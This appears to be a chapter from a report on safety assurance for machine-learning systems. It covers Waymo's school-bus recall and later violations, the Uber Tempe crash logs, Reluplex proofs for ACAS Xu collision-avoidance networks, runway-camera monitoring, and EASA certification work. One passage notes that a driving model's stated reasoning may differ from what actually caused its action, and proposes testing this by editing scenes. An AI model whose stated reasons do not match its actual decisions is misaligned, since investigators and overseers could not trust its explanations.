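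Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA that December. The taxis' software had a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a taxi that had correctly stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on. The feature was older than the release, but it caused this behaviour only when it interacted with the new predictions.

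The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, none of which had to go to a garage. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over the requirement to remain stationary. It also improved other behaviour around school buses. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions related to the fault.

Waymo's software recognised the bus but gave it the wrong kind of priority, so a perfect object classifier would not have solved the problem. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software did not recognise the pedestrian as a person.

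The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the taxi then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop signs. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. These preliminary findings suggest a different cause from the one in the recall, because a rule to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals cannot help if the system accepts an answer that there is no such bus.

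As in Tempe, a person meant to catch the software's mistakes did not prevent the failure. The Tempe operator received no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, whereas the assistant in Michigan received a direct question while the taxi was stationary. Asking a person for help works only if that person can see the scene clearly and answers correctly.

School districts counted more incidents than Waymo's recall report listed. By late January 2026, Austin had recorded 23 and Atlanta nine, as Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Atlanta's count started in May 2025, and the change described in the recall cannot have caused any incidents before the August release. Both districts asked Waymo not to operate while students were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo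 robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. It said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported completing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That would be a real improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and some violations, such as the first event listed in Waymo's recall report, do not lead to a citation.

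### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. The company says its vehicles have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It also told CBS News that it was confident its vehicles were safer than human drivers around school buses, and pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year.

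The comparison with human drivers is reasonable, but total violations aren't enough to make it, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo taxis. One would also need to know how often each group encounters a stopped school bus. The figure for pedestrian injuries is more informative because it compares rates, though it comes from the company. Even so, a fleet could injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still handle one situation badly. Encounters with stopped school buses are a small share of all driving, so they hardly affect the average, and the people at risk in them are nearly all children.

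A crash that injures a child can also be hard to interpret. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its system detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph. According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, detection and braking worked well. But the crash happened during drop-off hours, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, so the investigation includes how the taxi should behave in school zones (NHTSA, 2026). A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared.

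Road construction has also caused problems. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after three of them drove into a construction zone. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The state regulator said that similar incidents had happened in May, and that the ban would last until Waymo showed it had corrected the problem.

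### What investigators can learn from a vehicle's logs

The Tempe investigation shows how useful an explanation can be after a failure. Uber's system had separate modules that detected objects, predicted their paths and planned the car's movements. Each module passed its result to the next, and the car recorded these results. The planning software used the logged prediction "vehicle, travelling along the left lane", so the entry faithfully explains why the car did not brake at that moment, whereas an account produced afterwards might only be plausible.

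Investigators could also use the logs to separate the failures. The sensors had worked, but the software kept changing the pedestrian's classification, predicted the wrong paths and suppressed braking. Each fault suggested a different repair. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to stop suppressing emergency braking. In a simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This was encouraging, but the simulation repeated the crash that had led to the changes, so it doesn't show how the software would handle another unexpected road user.

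Even these detailed logs don't show why the software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle. The NTSB at one point attributes the misclassification to the absence of a crosswalk, but elsewhere treats the misclassification and the missing goal as separate limitations. Someone could investigate by replaying the sensor data with the bicycle removed or a crosswalk added to see whether the classification changed, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on X-rays.

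Investigators also depend on the company for this kind of evidence. Uber supplied the data and a playback of the crash. The NTSB could check the car's recorded movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but it could not check the classifications this way because Volvo's recorders contained none. The public explanation of Waymo's original defect came from Waymo itself, and NHTSA is now trying to determine what caused the later incidents.

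The school-bus case shows another limit of modular logs. The fault arose from the combination of the feature for priority vehicles and the new prediction method. Each had a sensible purpose, and an engineer who checked them separately might have found nothing wrong. Still, because the parts had distinct functions, Waymo's engineers could trace the behaviour to a particular change and decide on a correction by the end of October, less than six weeks after the first known event.

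Some newer driving systems use a single neural network that takes in sensor data and produces steering and braking commands or a planned path. It need not classify a pedestrian or predict her path as a separate step. If such a system had been driving in Tempe, its logs might have shown only what the sensors received and that the car did not brake. The car could also record the network's internal values, but these would not be labelled "vehicle" or "stationary". Investigators could train a classifier to look for such information in them, but the studies of X-ray models showed that a network can encode information without using it.

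Replaying the crash with altered inputs would work for a single network too, if the company had kept the exact version of the network and all the sensor data. It could show whether the network would have braked for a pedestrian without a bicycle. But investigators would have to think of the right changes to test. Uber's system discarded an object's earlier positions under an explicit design rule that engineers could describe. A network might have learned to give earlier positions too little weight in some situations, and investigators would find this hard to discover unless they already suspected it.

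A single network need not force a person pushing a bicycle into one of four classes, and it can pass on uncertain information that a modular system would discard. It might therefore avoid some failures like the one in Tempe, but its remaining failures might be harder to explain. Developers can make them easier to explain by training the network to also output object classes and predicted paths. These outputs would be useful evidence only if the driving commands depended on them. Otherwise the network could label a pedestrian correctly and still produce driving commands that don't take her into account.

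Some driving models from 2025 and 2026 also output their reasoning in words. A statement such as "I am blocking the bus, so I will move on" would have shown investigators Waymo's fault directly. However, the written reasoning may differ from what determined the model's action, as the invented descriptions of missing X-rays showed. Investigators could test the statement by editing the recorded scene so that the taxi was clearly not in the bus's way. If the model still drove on, something other than the stated reason must have been enough to cause the action.

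## Neural networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft

When a neural network is small and its task is narrow, researchers can sometimes prove in advance that it will never make a particular mistake. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked 45 neural networks from an early prototype of the system.

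### A two-gigabyte table and 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, takes its advice from a mathematical optimisation that weighs the risk of a collision against the number of unnecessary alerts. In the version for unmanned aircraft, developers stored this advice in a table that needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which they worried was too much for the computers certified for use in aircraft. Neural networks trained to reproduce the table need less than 3 megabytes.

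Each network takes five inputs:

1. the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
2. the direction in which the intruder lies
3. the intruder's heading compared with the aircraft's own
4. the aircraft's own speed
5. the intruder's speed

The network gives a score to each of five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

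The right advice also depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and on the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. The developers chose nine values for this time, from 0 to 100 seconds, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the five inputs vary continuously, so a network could give good advice in every simulated encounter and still give bad advice for inputs that fall between those simulated.

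### Checking a whole region of inputs

The program Reluplex closes this gap for one property at a time. A property is a requirement that the network's output must meet for every input in a given region. Reluplex searches the region for an input that violates the requirement. If it completes the search and finds none, the property holds for every input in the region, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested.

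The ReLU units make this search difficult. Without them, a network would be a set of linear equations, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method can handle efficiently. Each ReLU unit is still linear within each of its two cases, so the program can split the problem and check each case.

For example, suppose a network has one unit, which computes r = max(0, x − 1), where x is the distance to the intruder in miles. The score for "clear" is 5 − 2r, the score for "turn" is always 2, and the network advises the action with the lower score. An engineer wants to prove that the network never advises "clear" when the intruder is within two miles. The network would violate this only if the score for "clear" were below 2 at such a distance.

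- If the unit is off, x is at most 1 and r is 0. The score for "clear" is 5, so there is no violation.
- If the unit is on, x is at least 1 and r is x − 1. The score for "clear" is 7 − 2x, which is below 2 only when x is greater than 2.5. That is outside the region, so again there is no violation.

There is no third case, so the property holds for every distance from 0 to 2 miles. If the region extended to 3 miles, the second case would give a counterexample such as x = 2.8, where the score is 1.4.

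With 300 units, splitting every one would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every instance. Reluplex avoids most of the splits. It temporarily lets a unit's output be inconsistent with its input, repairs the inconsistency as the search continues, and splits a unit only after five such repairs. It also tracks the range of values that each unit can receive. In the example, a region from 1.5 to 2 miles would leave the unit always on, so it would not need splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled the rest.

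### Properties that held and properties that failed

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The table shows seven of them.

| Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, fails for 35 |
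| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never advise "clear" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Never advise "clear" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Advise "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network checked |
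| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | Advise "clear" or "weak left" | Fails for the 1 network checked |

The other three properties also held, each for a single network. Two of them require the network to advise "clear" when the intruder is far away. Some proofs were slow. The 41 in the first row took about 110 hours in total.

The 35 failures in the second row arose because the requirement was too strict, not because the networks were faulty. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may rate "clear" worst even when the intruder is distant. Katz and colleagues describe this behaviour as acceptable. In the last row, Reluplex found a real fault, an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the researchers said that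 retraining would address it.

The program uses ordinary rounded computer arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be much slower, so rounding errors could make a "proved" result wrong. Katz and colleagues measured these errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the results.

A certificate around a single input establishes less than any of these proofs. Katz and colleagues tested one network in this way at five points. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the input variables could alter the advice. At the other two, a change of 0.05 could alter it but a change of 0.025 could not. A network that always advised "strong right" would pass all these tests, like the classifier that always answers "ship", but it would fail the requirement to advise "clear" for a distant intruder. Single-input certificates also leave gaps between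 the tested points. If each certificate covered a tenth of the range of each of the five input variables, it would take at least 100,000 of them to cover the input space.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

The network is right not to advise "clear" when an intruder is approaching, but the proof of this property does not show that its advice prevents a collision. The advice may come too late. The property covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. If they flew straight at each other, they would meet in less than a second. Even if the aircraft began a strong turn immediately, it would have moved only about 22 feet sideways by then. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of the aircraft's motion to determine whether the advice prevents collisions.

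Such an analysis follows the network and both aircraft through time:

1. Divide all the possible positions, headings and speeds into small boxes.
2. For each box, use a tool such as Reluplex to find every advisory that the network might give there.
3. Calculate where the aircraft could be a moment later, given limits on how they can move.
4. Repeat this from every box they could reach, and check whether any sequence ends in a collision.

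The second step accounts for sensor error. If the measured distance can be wrong by 200 feet, the analysis must include every advisory the network gives for distances up to 200 feet outside the box.

Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, published an analysis of this type in 2019. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe under stated limits on the aircraft's motion, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those limits. Their method can also account for sensor error and delayed pilot responses. In 2022, Bak and Tran found encounters that ended in collisions with the early ACAS Xu prototype, even though they assumed perfect sensors, an immediate response to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. Their result doesn't contradict the 2017 proofs, which concern one advisory at a time.

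### Why this case suits proofs

The five inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can express a situation such as "near and approaching from the left" as limits on their values. The operational design domain, the system's approved operating conditions, can be expressed the same way. The broadest region that Katz and colleagues tried to check is a five-dimensional box that includes distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, own speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200.

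A runtime monitor then needs only a few comparisons to check whether the aircraft is still inside the box. If the aircraft slowed to 90 feet per second, the monitor could switch from the network to a fallback, such as a simpler avoidance rule or a remote pilot. But the inputs cover only one intruder, so a second one would not put any value outside its limits. The monitor would also accept a reading of 20,000 feet from a faulty sensor when the true distance was 2,000.

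The table also gives an agreed answer for each situation, so developers can compare a network with it at as many points as they like. It settled whether the "weak left" counterexample was a fault. However, a network that reproduces the table faithfully also reproduces any bad advice in it.

Fairness between groups of people is not an issue here, because none of the inputs describes a person. Explanations also matter less, because anyone who knows the aircraft's positions and speeds can judge whether "strong right" is sensible, even though nobody can follow the calculations of 300 units.

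### A camera that looks for the runway

Most of these advantages disappear if the network helps an aircraft to land by finding the runway in a camera image. Suppose its approved conditions are "daylight, paved runway". An image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels in three colours has three million values, and no set of limits on the individual values describes those conditions. If a pixel is dark in one suitable photograph and bright in another, its limits must allow every brightness in between. Together, the limits also allow every combination of such values across the image, and nearly all of those combinations look like noise.

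When a network finds the runway from camera images, engineers can't define the full set of inputs that a proof should cover. They could certify that small pixel changes to one photograph don't alter the answer, but not that the network finds the runway on every daylight approach. They also have no table of right answers. Developers can record where the aircraft was on past approaches, but this gives the right answer only for the images they have.

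A partial solution is a program that draws the runway from a few physical quantities, such as the aircraft's position, its tilt and the height of the sun. These quantities again form a box, so a proof could in principle cover the drawing program and the network together. But the proof would apply only to drawn images. Real camera images also contain glare, tyre marks and insects on the lens, which the program might leave out.

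Monitors can still check conditions that other instruments measure. The time and the aircraft's position give the height of the sun, a database gives the runway's surface, and a weather report gives the visibility. A monitor can also compare the network's position estimate with the one from satellite navigation, and reject the network's estimate if the two differ too much. This catches some wrong answers without having to recognise unfamiliar images. But the comparison is impossible when satellite navigation is unavailable, which is when a camera is most useful.

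An image of sunlight reflecting off a wet runway might pass all these checks and still mislead the network. A second network could look for unusual images, but the detectors tested on CIFAR-10 had guarantees only for particular images and collections. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images would also raise six false alarms on average during a normal one-minute approach if the camera takes ten images per second. The system could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, but that would delay its response to a real problem just before landing.

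### Safety engineering and average accuracy

Without proofs, developers have to rely more on testing. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains how safety engineering differs from the usual tests of machine learning. An accuracy score counts every error equally, whereas safety engineers try to identify every harm that a system could cause, and combine the severity and probability of each into a measure of risk. They then change the design until the risk falls below a tolerable level, which engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to work out together.

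Suppose one landing network misjudges the aircraft's position by a metre on one approach in 1,000, while another directs the aircraft to the wrong runway on one approach in 10,000. The second network is far more dangerous, but it looks better on average because it makes a tenth as many errors.

The amount of evidence required also depends on the possible harm. Many industries use four safety integrity levels. The committee suggests that traffic lights might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. Higher levels usually require more backup components, more rigorous testing and stricter limits on design and operation.

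Test flights alone could hardly show that a system is as safe as people expect airliners to be. According to the National Academies, the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. A developer would need about 27 million independent test flights without a fatal failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a landing system fails fatally no more often than that. The result would be valid only if the test flights represented the conditions in service.

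Developers in many industries instead assemble a safety case, which sets out evidence that their safeguards will work in the expected environments. The committee points out that this approach depends on defining those environments, because the system must operate in conditions similar to the ones its designers considered. Distribution shift is therefore a problem for safety engineering as well as for machine learning. The ISO 21448 standard for road vehicles covers the related danger that a system works as designed but meets a situation it cannot handle, much as Uber's software did in Tempe.

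*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), written by a group that included engineers from Airbus, Thales and Renault, explains why existing certification methods are hard to apply to learned components. It notes that ordinary software behaves according to its instructions, whereas a learned component's behavior depends largely on data. Its list of seven main challenges has separate entries for robustness, explainability, and the quality and representativeness of data, but none for fairness. Another entry is specifiability, which the words "daylight, paved runway" illustrate.

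### What European regulators and standards bodies ask for

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists questions that a regulator might ask a developer about the same subjects. The table summarises four of these questions and applies them to the two examples.

| Subject | What EASA asks about | ACAS Xu networks | Camera-based landing |
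|---|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | How developers selected and labelled the data, and whether the data are representative | Developers can sample the box as densely as they like | No list of conditions is complete |
| Generalisation | How developers verify that the model performs well enough and generalises | Proofs over regions and comparison with the table | Tests on new approaches, valid for similar conditions |
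| Explainability | Whether people have the information they need about the system's purpose, limits and outputs | People can judge an advisory from the positions and speeds | A pilot can check a marked runway only if the real one is visible |
| Monitoring | How someone will detect worse performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour | Limits on the inputs catch some problems | Other instruments catch some problems |

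EASA also asks whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases as well as normal ones, and warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A certificate of robustness to small input changes would therefore address only a small part of EASA's list. The list also includes fairness, especially where a system may influence safety-related decisions or uses sensitive personal data. Collision avoidance may raise no question of fairness between groups, but other uses of AI in aviation can.

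EASA's detailed texts on AI were still guidance or proposals in September 2026. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be far away or absent.

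In November 2025, EASA published a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA intends it to support the aviation uses that the Act identifies and to allow extension to others later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March 2026, that EASA had not responded to the comments by September, and that a second proposal will follow with requirements for particular areas of aviation.

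Engineers also need a process standard, which describes how to develop a product and obtain approval for it. A joint group from two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing one since 2019, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, EUROCAE invited comments on a draft (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed it as under development. EUROCAE plans to publish reports on human factors and information security at the end of 2026, and supporting information for ED-324 in June 2027.

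Developers can draw on some research in the meantime. EASA (2024) published the final report of a research project that assessed methods for checking whether data are representative and whether a model generalises and is robust. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) offered what they call the first rigorous account of operational design domains for such products.

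But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools or processes to use, so it is still unclear how developers should meet its objectives. The paper proposes that they first describe how people will use the whole system and where it will operate, then derive the machine learning component's operational design domain from this. For the landing camera, they might replace "daylight, paved runway" with ten measurable conditions, such as the height of the sun, the visibility and the state of the runway markings. A monitor could check these more easily, but if each condition had five levels, the data would have to cover almost ten million combinations.
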